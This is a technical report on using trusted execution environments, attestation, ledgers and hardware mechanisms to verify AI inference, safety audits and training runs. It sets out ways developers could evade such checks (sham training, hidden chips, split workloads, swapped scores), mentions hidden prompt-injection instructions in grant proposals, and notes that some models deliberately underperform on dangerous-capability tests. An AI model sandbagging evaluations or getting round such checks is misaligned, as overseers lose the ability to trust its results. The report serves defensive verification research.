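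### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without protection on a single machine containing eight Blackwell B200s. They work for Confidential.ai, which would benefit from low overhead figures, but they also publish the high ones.

| Workload | Cost of protection |
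|---|---|
| One GPU answering questions, standard software | 34–39% of throughput |
| One GPU answering questions, adapted software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Four GPUs serving a large model, long answers | About 1.5% of throughput |
| Eight GPUs serving the same model, long answers | About 3% of throughput |
| Eight GPUs serving the same model, short answers | About 14% of throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% more time |
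| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

The GPU's arithmetic is as fast as before, and the delays arise when chips communicate. Each time the CPU gives the GPU a task, encryption raises the cost from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. One widely used server program gives the GPU about 185 tasks for each step of an answer, which adds

185 × 12.2 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

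to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Software that bundles the tasks avoids most of this. It can't avoid the cost of encrypting NVLink, which is why training suffers more: GPUs in training constantly exchange results. Asad and Grunseid put the loss of bandwidth in such exchanges at about 10%, although their own figures for the most common one, a fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, give nearly 16%.

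These results come from a single machine and exclude the time attestation takes. Developers train the largest models on many machines, normally with network cards that read GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this direct access, so data has to pass through the CPU's encrypted buffers to reach another machine. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the delay this adds. They expect Trusted I/O to remove the need for these buffers, but their machine didn't yet support it.

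## How can outsiders verify AI inference and safety evaluations?

Suppose a user is about to ask a chatbot about her health. Her software has checked the server's SEV-SNP report and confirmed that her connection ends inside the attested virtual machine. She now has an authentic measurement, 96 hexadecimal digits long, but she can't tell from it whether the measured program keeps a copy of what she types.

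### Giving the hash a meaning

*Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, describes how an outsider could in principle check attested code herself. She would download the source code with all its dependencies and build tools, read everything in search of backdoors, compile it, and compare the resulting hash with the attested one. The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always compiles to exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often include details that vary between computers, which makes the hashes differ.

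To make a build reproducible, the developer has to fix the exact version of every input, including the compiler and the system libraries. Gloria Z notes that few developers do this. A common substitute is a trusted builder, such as GitHub's automated build service. The builder compiles the program and signs a statement linking the source to the result, so the user has to trust the builder.

Even with a reproducible build, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues consider it unworkable for every user to review the code. Reviewers miss serious flaws for years, and cloud services often change weekly, sometimes to fix a security hole that can't wait for every user's review. They propose recording all the code instead, so that an auditor can trace bad code to whoever approved it.

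The Code Transparency Service keeps a public ledger from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Before a developer deploys version 12 of its chatbot, it signs a claim containing the program's hash and registers it. The service checks the claim against its rules, which might require approved versions of certain libraries, and returns a receipt. The receipt contains a signed Merkle root and the hashes needed to compute that root from the claim. When a user connects, her software sends nothing unless it receives the hardware certificate, the attestation report, the developer's claim with the same hash, and the receipt.

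Suppose a government orders the developer to spy on one user, and the developer sends only her connections to a modified program. The attestation report is genuine, the developer has signed the program, and the answers look the same. If her software connects only to programs registered in a public ledger, the developer has to register the modified program there first, and an auditor may ask what it is for. Otherwise, nobody else would see the program's hash. A recent receipt from the ledger can also show that version 12 was still the latest yesterday, so a cloud company can't quietly go back to version 9, which has known security flaws.

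The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a log stops an operator from hiding a malicious build but doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected the build. The ledger's operator could also show different ledgers to different people, though their signed receipts would prove the fraud.

The hash also has to cover everything that affects the program's behaviour. Suppose the chatbot records conversations only if someone starts it with a certain option, and the measurement leaves out start-up options. The hash is then the same whether or not the chatbot records conversations. Gloria Z reports that the security company Trail of Bits heavily emphasised such omissions as a source of vulnerabilities in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system.

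### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced a service of this kind in 2024. When an iPhone can't handle a request to Apple's AI features itself, it sends the request to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), originally a set of servers built on Apple's own chips. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes the measurements of all PCC code in an append-only log. The phone gets a short list of available servers. It automatically validates their certificates, compares their attested measurements with the log, and encrypts the request only to servers that match.

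The design also makes it hard for an attacker who has compromised one server to send a particular person's requests there. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and the request doesn't identify the user to the equipment that chooses the servers.

Outsiders can inspect the software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a recent Mac check the log's consistency, download the compiled programs for each release and run them in a virtual machine. Apple offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged position on the network, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attack.

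Researchers can read the source code of only some security-critical components, which Apple publishes under a limited licence. They have to work out the rest from the compiled programs. Apple gives itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish it, and until then phones may send personal data to software that no independent researcher has seen. The log entry does prevent Apple from publishing a different program afterwards.

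Apple makes the chips in its own servers, certifies their keys, and writes both the server software and the phone software that checks it. In the RATS architecture, Apple is the endorser, the reference value provider and, in effect, the author of the verifier. Attestation can't rule out that Apple has certified a key held outside a genuine server, so Apple relies on ordinary controls for that. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the case, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the servers reach the data centre. The accounting firm Ernst & Young has also examined Apple's claims about its provisioning controls between May 2025 and April 2026, in a report that accompanies Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026).

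Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple announced in June 2026 that it was extending PCC to Google's data centres. These machines use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that any component that could leak user data if compromised will be attested using roots of trust from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest vendor shouldn't be able to fake the attestation alone. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware, and phones still accept only software that Apple has approved. The full protections were due to arrive gradually over a summer preview, with an updated security guide later in the year, so it is too early to treat the new version as equal to the old one.

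Google's own service, Private AI Compute, runs work on ordinary processors inside an AMD-based TEE. For models on its own accelerators, Google uses a hardened platform whose properties it calls "comparable to a typical TEE", which is a weaker claim than saying the platform is a TEE.

If Apple alone could verify its servers' reports, a phone would have to take Apple's word that a server was running a logged release. Researchers could still study every release in the log, but they couldn't show that any server was running one.

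### Attestable Audits

A user who knows which program handles a prompt still doesn't know whether the model is safe. An independent test might show this, but the developer won't share its weights with the auditor, and the auditor won't share the test questions because the developer could train the model to answer them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose that the two sides give the weights and questions to a TEE.

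| Party | What it supplies | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model | The score and the hash of the test, but not the questions |
| Auditor | The test program and the questions | The score and the hash of the model, but not the weights |
| Regulator | Its agreement to the test | The test program, the questions and the score |
| Cloud company | The machine | Encrypted data, and everything in the public log |
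| User | Her prompt | Her answer, and everything in the public log |

After the auditor and the regulator have agreed on a test, the audit proceeds as follows:

1. A TEE starts from a public software image, generates a key pair, and publishes an attestation that covers its public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation, then encrypt their material so that only the TEE can read it, and upload it.
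3. The TEE hashes the model and the test, runs the test in a sandbox, and produces one overall score R.
4. The TEE publishes R with a second attestation, which links the score to the two hashes, and shuts down.

The second attestation should amount to

Sign(vendor's key; image measurement, H(model), H(test program || questions), R)

Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation binds the result R, but their pseudocode includes only the two hashes in the attested data and publishes R separately. If someone implemented the pseudocode exactly, a developer could replace R with a better score and publish it with the genuine attestation. Adding R to the attested data would prevent this.

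When a user later wants to use the audited model, a new TEE downloads the audit's attestation from the log. The developer loads the model, and the TEE stops if the model's hash isn't the expected one. Each answer comes with an attestation covering the model's hash, the user's prompt, the answer and R. The user's software checks the vendor's signature and the image measurement, looks up the model's hash in the log, confirms that the regulator approved the test, and compares the prompt and answer with what she sent and received.

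If a model with an excellent audit score gives a user a dangerous answer, she can take the attestation to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. The regulator can verify that she didn't invent the answer. Similarly, the operator of a self-driving car could use an attestation to show in court which model was driving at the time of an accident, and that it had passed its audit.

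If instead only the developer could verify the TEE's evidence, the developer could compute a valid tag for any score, and the user's complaint would be no more convincing than a screenshot. The audit would already fail at step 2, because the auditor couldn't tell whether the public key came from a TEE or from the developer's laptop. He would risk giving his confidential questions to the company he was testing.

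### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, the TEE offered by Amazon Web Services (AWS). Nitro Enclaves cannot access a GPU, so the researchers used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compressed its weights to 4 bits each to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects; XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke offensive answers.

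| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct on MMLU | Toxic answers on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself slows the model by only about 10%. It roughly doubles the cost because AWS requires a larger machine, half of whose cores stay outside the enclave. Most of the remaining cost comes from using a processor instead of a GPU. The paper puts the prototype at 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that is the ratio for the four-core machine without an enclave. The enclave's own ratio is

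5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48.

At these rates, a test of a million tokens would take more than six days and cost $58 in the enclave, compared with 83 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU. The researchers expect a version on GPUs with confidential mode to reduce the overhead to about five times. Asad and Grunseid's later results on Blackwell GPUs suggest the overhead could be much lower than that.

A developer may audit a compressed model but want to serve the full one, so the researchers add a preparation step in which a TEE compresses the model and attests to the hashes of both versions. This proves that the small model came from the large one, but not that they behave alike. That matters because MMLU scores differed by 7.5 points between the enclave and the GPU, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

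AWS both vouches for Nitro hardware and runs it, whereas AMD or Intel hardware in a rented data centre is usually run by a different company from the one that vouches for the chip. The developer, the auditor and the users all have to trust AWS to isolate the enclave and to sign only true reports, so the evidence doesn't protect them against AWS itself. An auditor who doubts AWS could repeat the test on AMD and Intel machines, and then anyone who trusts one of the three vendors can believe the score. But the developer would have to upload its weights to all three systems, and a flaw in any of them could leak the weights or the auditor's questions.

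### A true score for the wrong thing

An attested score is only as useful as the test that produced it. MMLU and XSum measure knowledge and summarising, so a good result on them is almost no evidence of whether a model is dangerous. Some models can also deliberately underperform when tested for dangerous abilities, and the TEE will accurately record the low score. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train on them, but also prevents the public from judging their quality. The auditor could publish the questions after retiring the test, and anyone could then check them against the hash in the log.

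A developer that runs its own machines could also mislead outsiders by discarding a poor result and running the test again, because the operator carries all the TEE's network traffic. Another run may give a better score. The same compressed model scored 52.6%, 51.4% and 48.6% on MMLU in the three set-ups without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. The auditor would notice the repeated runs, because each one requires uploading the test again, but somebody who reads only the log would not.

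An audit attestation shows that a model with a certain hash received a certain score, but not that the public uses that model. Only the inference TEE links the hash to a real conversation, and only for users whose software checks the attestation. The developer could still serve everyone else a different model from an ordinary server, so the auditor again has to connect as an ordinary user and treat any answer without an attestation as a failure.

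Gloria Z warns that two models that behave differently could have the same hash if the hashing scheme leaves out how the weights fit together, perhaps to keep the model's design secret. Even a good hash of the weights doesn't cover the instructions, filters and tools that a developer adds around the model, all of which can change how safe the model is in use.

### Checking one decision at a time

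*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the idea to individual decisions. In its scenario, a public agency uses a language model to score research proposals before a human panel decides which to fund. The agency keeps the model and the scoring rubric secret, because applicants would otherwise write for the model instead of doing better science. But a rejected applicant wants to know that the agency applied its declared rubric to the text she submitted.

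For each proposal, the system produces an "attested evaluation bundle" containing a hash of the original file, a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read, a measurement of the model and rubric, the time, and the model's output. The TEE signs the output before releasing it.

Suppose an applicant receives 61 points and suspects that the agency used last year's rubric. She hashes her copy of the file and compares it with the hash in the bundle. An appeals board compares the measurement with the one approved for this year. Neither has to read the rubric. If an official had changed the score from 71 to 61 afterwards, the signature would no longer match.

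The weak point is the cleaning step, because it happens before the text reaches the TEE. Applicants can hide instructions to the model in white text or a file's metadata, such as an order to give the highest score, so the agency's software removes everything except the readable text and section structure. It lists anything suspicious in a report that becomes part of the bundle. If the software also dropped the applicant's best page, the TEE would score what was left and sign the result, and both hashes would be accurate. The board could catch this by cleaning the original file again and checking the result against the second hash, provided it has the same software and that software always gives the same output. Moving the cleaning into the TEE would be safer, but the board would then have more attested code to review.

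Bicakci claims that attestation can show which model and rubric processed which input, but not that the evaluation was fair. A score with a valid signature can still be biased. The paper cites research in which language models' scores partly agreed with experts' but showed biases related to a proposal's length, its framing and signs of the applicant's institution.

If the agency owned the model and only the agency could verify the evidence, it could wait until an appeal began and then produce a matching bundle for any rubric and any score. The appeals board would be relying on the agency it was supposed to review.

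### Monitoring without reading the conversations

Gloria Z argues that stopping the misuse of AI doesn't require anybody to read what users write, though people who want to stop it often assume it does. Gloria Z wrote the essay during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, but it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views.

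The proposal is to let auditors check how a company processes conversations without seeing them. The company would run its models in TEEs, with attested code that passes every prompt through safety filters, enforces access rules, and records how much computation each request took. When a filter flags a conversation, the code would send it to a second private system, which decides what to do about it. An auditor would request attestation reports, much as a user does, and read the code. Outsiders could use the same method to check that a government wasn't using the system for surveillance.

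Gloria Z expects companies to build much of this for commercial reasons. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil already use TEEs to convince customers that nobody reads their prompts, which requires logs, auditable builds and software that checks reports. Governments could add their own requirements to these systems instead of persuading companies to build new ones. This seems plausible for the basic infrastructure, but less so for protection against a hostile state, which Gloria Z acknowledges few customers will pay for.

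With directed attestation, users couldn't tell whether the filters were sending all their conversations to the company, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the filters were running at all.

Companies may also resist publishing their inference code, which contains trade secrets. Gloria Z thinks the weights can stay private without much harm, since the code treats them as data, but is unsure whether an auditor can judge such complicated software after seeing only part of it.

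The largest gap concerns computation that nobody reports. An attestation report describes one virtual machine, and the operator can start a second one on the same computer without any filters. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, and the company diverts 1% of that capacity to secret training. It would reach 10^24 operations, a strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in

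10^24 / (100 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds,

or about 116 days. An auditor who had verified the other 99% might well think that he had seen everything.

Gloria Z suggests several ways to narrow this gap, including measuring the building's electricity use and network traffic and repeating randomly chosen computations to check whether the company declared them correctly. An auditor could also demand a quick calculation that uses the declared model's weights. A GPU that had unloaded those weights to make room for other work couldn't finish in time. Researchers have shown that some TEE-based verification methods work with small models but haven't yet tested them on the largest ones.

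## How can outsiders verify AI training?

An auditor can check which model a server is running by sending it a nonce and waiting a few seconds for a reply. He usually can't do this for training, because by the time anybody asks how a developer trained a model, the run has ended and the machines are doing something else. He has to judge claims about the run from records the machines made at the time.

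Suppose a developer claims that it trained a model on 900 accelerators over 90 days, using data with no dangerous biological sequences. The accelerators constantly exchange results, so one machine running the wrong code can affect the weights on all the others. An auditor therefore needs evidence from every machine. During the run, engineers also fix bugs, add data, replace broken machines and restart from checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. The auditor needs a new reference value each time the code changes.

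Evidence about a training run has to convince people who took no part in it, perhaps years later. That rules out directed attestation, because the developer could forge the records. Somebody also has to store the signed records with the certificates in use at the time and timestamps that later readers can trust.

### Tying a model to its data

Laminator, which Duddu, Gunn and Asokan published in 2025, trains a model inside an SGX enclave and attests to what went in and what came out. As Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, describes it, the evidence for a training run amounts to

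Sign(processor's key; enclave measurement, H(data), H(architecture), H(settings), H(model))

The architecture is the model's layout before training. Anyone with Intel's certificates can verify the signature without seeing the data or the weights.

Laminator can also attest that a dataset has certain statistics, or that a model got a certain test score. The hashes link these attestations. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a medical model was trained on data from enough older patients. One attestation links H(data) to the age distribution, another links H(data) to H(model), and a third links H(model) to a test score. The regulator can conclude that the model with that score was trained on data with that age distribution. The developer can give the same attestations to any number of regulators, and none of them has to contact the enclave.

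Zero-knowledge proofs could do the same without trusting Intel, but Asokan cites a figure of about 15 minutes for each training step. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

SGX can't use a GPU and has too little protected memory for large models, so Laminator's tests used only small classifiers. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam et al., 2026) extends the method to language models by using Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100, and includes the GPU's own report in the evidence.

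Large datasets cause a further problem. They don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk and the program reads records from it in random order. An operator could show the TEE one version of a record when it hashes the dataset and another when it trains on it. The researchers use a multiset hash, which the TEE updates each time it reads a record. A simple version adds up the hashes of the individual records:

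MSH(data) = H(record 1) + H(record 2) + … + H(record n), modulo a large number

A multiset hash doesn't depend on the order of the records, but changing any record changes the hash. Most published datasets come with an ordinary hash, so the trusted execution environment (TEE) also has to attest that both hashes describe the same data. Developers normally clean and reformat data before training. This step needs its own attestation, because otherwise the regulator's statistics might describe a different dataset from the one used to train the model.

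The table shows the extra running time that Asokan reports for each kind of attestation.

| What the TEE attests | Laminator | PAL*M, data in memory | PAL*M, data on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of a dataset | 0.36–2.05% | 0.015% | 67.95% |
| Training | Under 0.01% to 0.32% | 0.01% | 5.66% |
| Fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.09–0.18% | 0.72–1.35% |
| Evaluation | Under 0.01% to 0.35% | 0.12–2.60% | 0.17–10.11% |

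Measuring a dataset on disk adds a lot of overhead, but it happens only once per dataset. These figures cover attestation and presumably exclude the overhead of the TEE itself. The largest language model tested had 8 billion parameters, so the figures don't show how much overhead attestation would add to a run on thousands of machines.

### A certificate for any program

Akkus and Rimac (2026), in *CACTEE*, describe a more general system, built at Nokia Bell Labs, that can certify the output of any program whose code is public. A small SGX enclave called the controller starts a confidential virtual machine, attests it, installs the software and keeps sole administrative access. To certify a training run, a developer would:

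1. attest the controller and check that it runs the published code;
2. upload the training code, which has to be public, and the data, which can stay secret;
3. wait while the virtual machine runs the code and hashes every input and output;
4. collect the model and the controller's certificate.

The certificate contains two signatures:

Sign(Intel-certified key; controller measurement, H(pk))

Sign(sk; H(service code), H(installed software), location, H(training code), H(inputs), H(outputs), energy use)

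The controller generates the key pair (sk, pk) when it starts. To check the certificate, an auditor verifies the first signature, compares the controller's measurement with its published source code, and uses pk to verify the second signature. The auditor then compares the hashes with the model and training code provided. The auditor can do all of this after the enclave has shut down, but doesn't see the virtual machine's own report and so has to trust that the controller's code checked it.

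A certificate can include earlier certificates for its inputs. For example, if the developer has already certified that its dataset contains no dangerous biological sequences, the model's certificate can include that one. A certificate doesn't have to include the time, so an auditor who cares about dates has to insist on it.

CACTEE records the location and energy use of a training run because nobody can measure them afterward. It estimates the location from the cloud company's records, databases of internet addresses, and response times from servers in known places. It estimates energy use from the hardware's specifications and any data the vendors' tools provide. Akkus and Rimac call both methods proofs of concept. A cloud company could distort the response times by redirecting traffic.

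CACTEE was tested on 12 examples with datasets, models and software, but none was a training run. The closest was running a benchmark on a model with 135 million parameters, which took 65 minutes and about 119 watt-hours. No times are reported for the same jobs without CACTEE, so its overhead is unknown. Most of the certificates were between 14 and 25 kilobytes, but one reached about 178 megabytes because a certificate lists a hash for every file.

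CACTEE would need changes for a large training run. It runs the developer's code without network access to stop secret data leaking out, but a run on 900 accelerators can't work without a network. Akkus and Rimac also exclude physical attacks and assume that the asset's owner doesn't collude with the service provider, but a developer with its own data centre may be both.

### Real certificates for sham training

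Even a perfect certificate shows only that certain code turned certain inputs into a certain model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how a developer could exploit this. The developer first trains a model in secret on forbidden data, then hides the finished weights in an innocent-looking dataset and writes "training" code that copies them out instead of learning anything. If the developer runs this code in Laminator or CACTEE, every hash in the certificate is correct.

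The auditor therefore has to examine the code. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring it to have the structure of real training. If W_i is the weights after step i and X_i is the data for the next step, the code has to compute

g_i = ∇L(f(W_i, X_i))

W_(i+1) = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i)

Here f is the model, L measures its error, and the gradient g_i shows how to change the weights to reduce that error. The function u turns the gradients computed so far into an update. It must be short so that it has no room for an instruction to overwrite W with stored values. The auditor can then concentrate on f and L, where a developer could still hide something.

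The auditor can also have a trusted computer repeat random segments of the run, starting from one checkpoint and checking that the result roughly matches the next. This doesn't depend on attestation by the developer's chips. But a developer could join pieces of different runs, and random checks would probably miss the few segments that contain the joins. The auditor therefore needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Requiring a random starting point and a random data order also defeats attacks that depend on carefully arranged data. These defences have had little experimental testing, and Baker and colleagues warn that new attacks may get past them.

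### Certificates the developer can't decline

A developer chooses which runs to put through Laminator or CACTEE. Baker and colleagues instead want certificates for every large workload, whether or not the developer agrees. Their report, a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer-reviewed, proposes six largely independent layers of verification for international agreements. Workload certificates belong to the first layer, which uses security features inside the chips. The other five use network taps, power meters and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

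Workload certificates depend on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software would then do the following for every workload:

1. The developer declares whether the job is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. The system software checks this declaration against the code and the data that the chip actually processes.
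3. It tests whether the model and data satisfy the agreed rules, or records enough for somebody to test them later.
4. It signs a certificate with a key that the developer can't read.

The second step is the hardest. A developer could disguise the weights of a forbidden model as the output of a weather simulation, so the software must do more than inspect what enters and leaves the cluster. Baker and colleagues list reliable detection of disguised weights and data as an open research problem.

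A developer could also mix in chips that lack the required software and use them for the unrecorded work. To prevent this, each chip could require a certificate from the others before exchanging data, or the controlling processor could list every chip in the cluster on the certificate.

### Counting operations with flexHEG

Some rules limit the number of operations used to train a model, as a rough proxy for its capabilities. These operations are hard to count from a developer's declarations. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre for inference and 20% for training, but uses all of it for one training run.

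The flexHEG proposal adds a separate processor to each accelerator, or to a small group of them, inside a case that reveals or resists tampering. In its most developed design, this processor, called an interlock, is on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. The interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the accelerator's internal workings as much.

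Each interlock keeps a log with one entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its own data. Whenever it sends data, it sends the log too. The receiving interlock adds any new entries, and for those it already has it keeps the higher number:

count(s) = max(own count for s, received count for s)

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's log then lists 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. If each interlock kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. Each log entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million accelerators would be roughly 30 megabytes.

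In the 80/20 example, the accelerators reported as doing inference would appear in the trained model's log because they helped train it. When the model leaves the cluster, the interlock can sign a certificate that includes the full log, and anyone with the right public key could check it later.

The developer could still stop a run just below the limit, save the weights, and load them into a "new" run as ordinary data. To prevent this, the interlock logs the hash and size of everything that enters. An auditor must have inspected that data, or somebody must have recorded its hash long before. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30.) The log can also miss work whose output never leaves the accelerator, such as failed attempts to generate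 training data.

The interlock has to measure or estimate how many operations its own accelerator has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading performance counters (which NVIDIA disables in confidential mode), examining the code or estimating the number from power use. The interlock would also have to encrypt the data it sends. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% as much computing power as the chip itself has.

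### The missing 100 chips

A valid certificate shows that a declared run happened, but not that no other run did. Suppose the developer from the start of this section actually has 1,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and gets about 40% of that in practice. It reports the run on 900 of them, which over 90 days (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) performs

900 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

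The other 100 accelerators train a secret model using 3.1 × 10^23 operations. However thoroughly the regulator checks the certificates for the 900 accelerators, he will find nothing wrong, because they are all true.

The regulator needs a total to compare the certificates with, and a chip registry could supply one. It would record each accelerator's identifier, owner and location from manufacture to destruction. If the registry lists 1,000 accelerators for a developer and the certificates name 900, the regulator can ask about the other 100. Baker and colleagues mention a registry as one way to declare who owns chips, and suggest inspecting random samples to check that the chips are where their owners say. Chips sold before the registry existed would be hard to add, and the registry would miss any diverted before registration.

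The developer might answer that the 100 chips were idle. Signed counters would test this. Each chip could count the certificates it has ever issued and store the count in memory that can only count upwards. The regulator sends a nonce, and the chip returns the count with a signature. If chip 950 has issued 12 certificates and the developer has handed over none, the developer is hiding 12 workloads. Each chip could instead sign a count of its working hours. Over 90 days, the 100 chips have 216,000 hours available. If their counters showed that they worked for most of those hours, the developer's claim would be false.

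These counters work only if the developer can't start the chip with software that omits the counting. On many chips, the owner can turn off secure boot. Baker and colleagues suggest removing that option with a firmware update, or adding a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved software.

A more careful developer would say that all 1,000 accelerators worked on the declared run. The regulator then has to judge whether that run needed so many:

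hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the workload achieves. If the regulator assumes 40%, the declared run explains

2.8 × 10^24 / (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.40) ≈ 1,944,000 hours,

and 216,000 are missing. If he assumes 36%, the same run explains all 2,160,000 hours and the secret model disappears from the accounts. An error of four percentage points is enough to hide 100 chips, while utilisation in practice ranges from below 1% to about 90%, according to Baker and colleagues.

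A verifier could assume a high chip efficiency to be safe, but would then accuse honest developers. If the verifier assumed 50%, a developer that used all 1,000 chips on its declared run at 40% efficiency would seem to be hiding a fifth of its capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest helping developers reach the assumed efficiency and comparing each chip's pattern of power use with the pattern the declared workload should produce. They still expect large errors, so they consider the method suited to agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computation.

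Looking for suspiciously large jobs doesn't solve the problem either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a single operator can split a large workload into smaller ones that look innocent. The secret run on 100 chips could appear as ten unrelated jobs on ten chips each.

If the 100 chips are in another building and missing from the registry, no evidence from the declared data centre will reveal them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges the same limit for flexHEG, which can't show what happens in data centres that don't use it. The regulator then depends on satellite images, suppliers' records, and whistleblowers. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, so a secret project of that size would involve many potential whistleblowers. But a state could choose a smaller and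 more loyal team, and AI may reduce the number of engineers it needs.

### Watching the network instead

A state may not accept certificates from a chip that its rival designed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, argues that researchers should largely give up on building complex processors that both sides can trust and monitor the cables instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that does this by hashing and timestamping all traffic entering or leaving a data centre.

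The procedure in the working draft has four steps:

1. Simple devices on the cables hash all traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The developer keeps the original data, or makes sure that it can reproduce the data exactly.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to put the matching data into a sealed computer system in its own building.
4. Each side's computer checks the hashes and has the declared computation repeated. If the two computers agree, only the verdict leaves the building.

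The developer recalculates the hashes to check that the devices aren't leaking its secrets. The verifier relies on devices and computers from its own suppliers. Both sides inspect the chip-free glass splitters that copy the light in the cables. The accelerators don't need to provide any attestation, and the equipment can be added to existing data centres.

Network records would also help with the missing 100 chips. The secret training run has to receive data and send out its finished weights. To match this traffic to a declared workload, the developer would have to lie, and the verifier's computer may expose the lie when it repeats the work. Suppose the secret run produces 10% of the hashed records. If the verifier checks 50 records at random, the chance of missing the run is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But a training run can load its data once and work for weeks without sending anything out.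 If the run produces only 0.1% of the records, the verifier needs to check about 3,000 to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

Training is harder to monitor with network taps than inference. A tap outside a group of a few hundred accelerators can record the questions an inference server receives and the answers it sends. In training, the most informative traffic passes between the accelerators. The verifier can either place taps around the whole cluster, which reveal little of what happens inside, or tap the internal links, which are much faster. Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to tap the links between individual chips, because NVLink is proprietary and accelerators come packaged with their memory.

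Taps between servers are more practical, but each would have to handle about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill nearly 780,000 one-terabyte drives in 90 days. The developer would therefore have to reproduce most of the traffic on demand instead of storing it, and small random differences between runs of the same program make exact reproduction difficult. Encryption is another obstacle, because the developer would have to share the keys with the sealed system or turn confidential mode off. To make network records useful, a developer might therefore have to weaken the protection that attestation relies on.

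Even when a cluster's traffic is readable, nobody has a complete method for using it to prove that the cluster ran only the declared program. The draft also assumes regular inspections and either guards or cameras, since a cable that bypasses the taps would defeat the system. Its target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%, on the expectation that governments and companies would not accept it otherwise.

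### What exists already

TEEs like the one Asad and Grunseid tested are on sale and can protect a training run on a single machine. Most of the tools needed to turn the TEEs' reports into a complete record of a developer's training are still at the design stage.

| Part | State | New hardware needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for single runs, as in CACTEE | Working research software | No, but it needs chips with TEEs |
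| Certificates for every workload | Design; a limited version without the guarantee of completeness exists | Perhaps not, if firmware can make secure boot permanent and the chips are secure enough |
| flexHEG added to existing accelerators | Design | Yes, for example a replacement network card and a sealed case |
| flexHEG built into accelerators | Design | Yes, new accelerators |
| Taps between servers | Design based mostly on existing parts | Yes, but the accelerators stay |
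| Taps between individual chips | Proposal | Yes, redesigned links or packaging |

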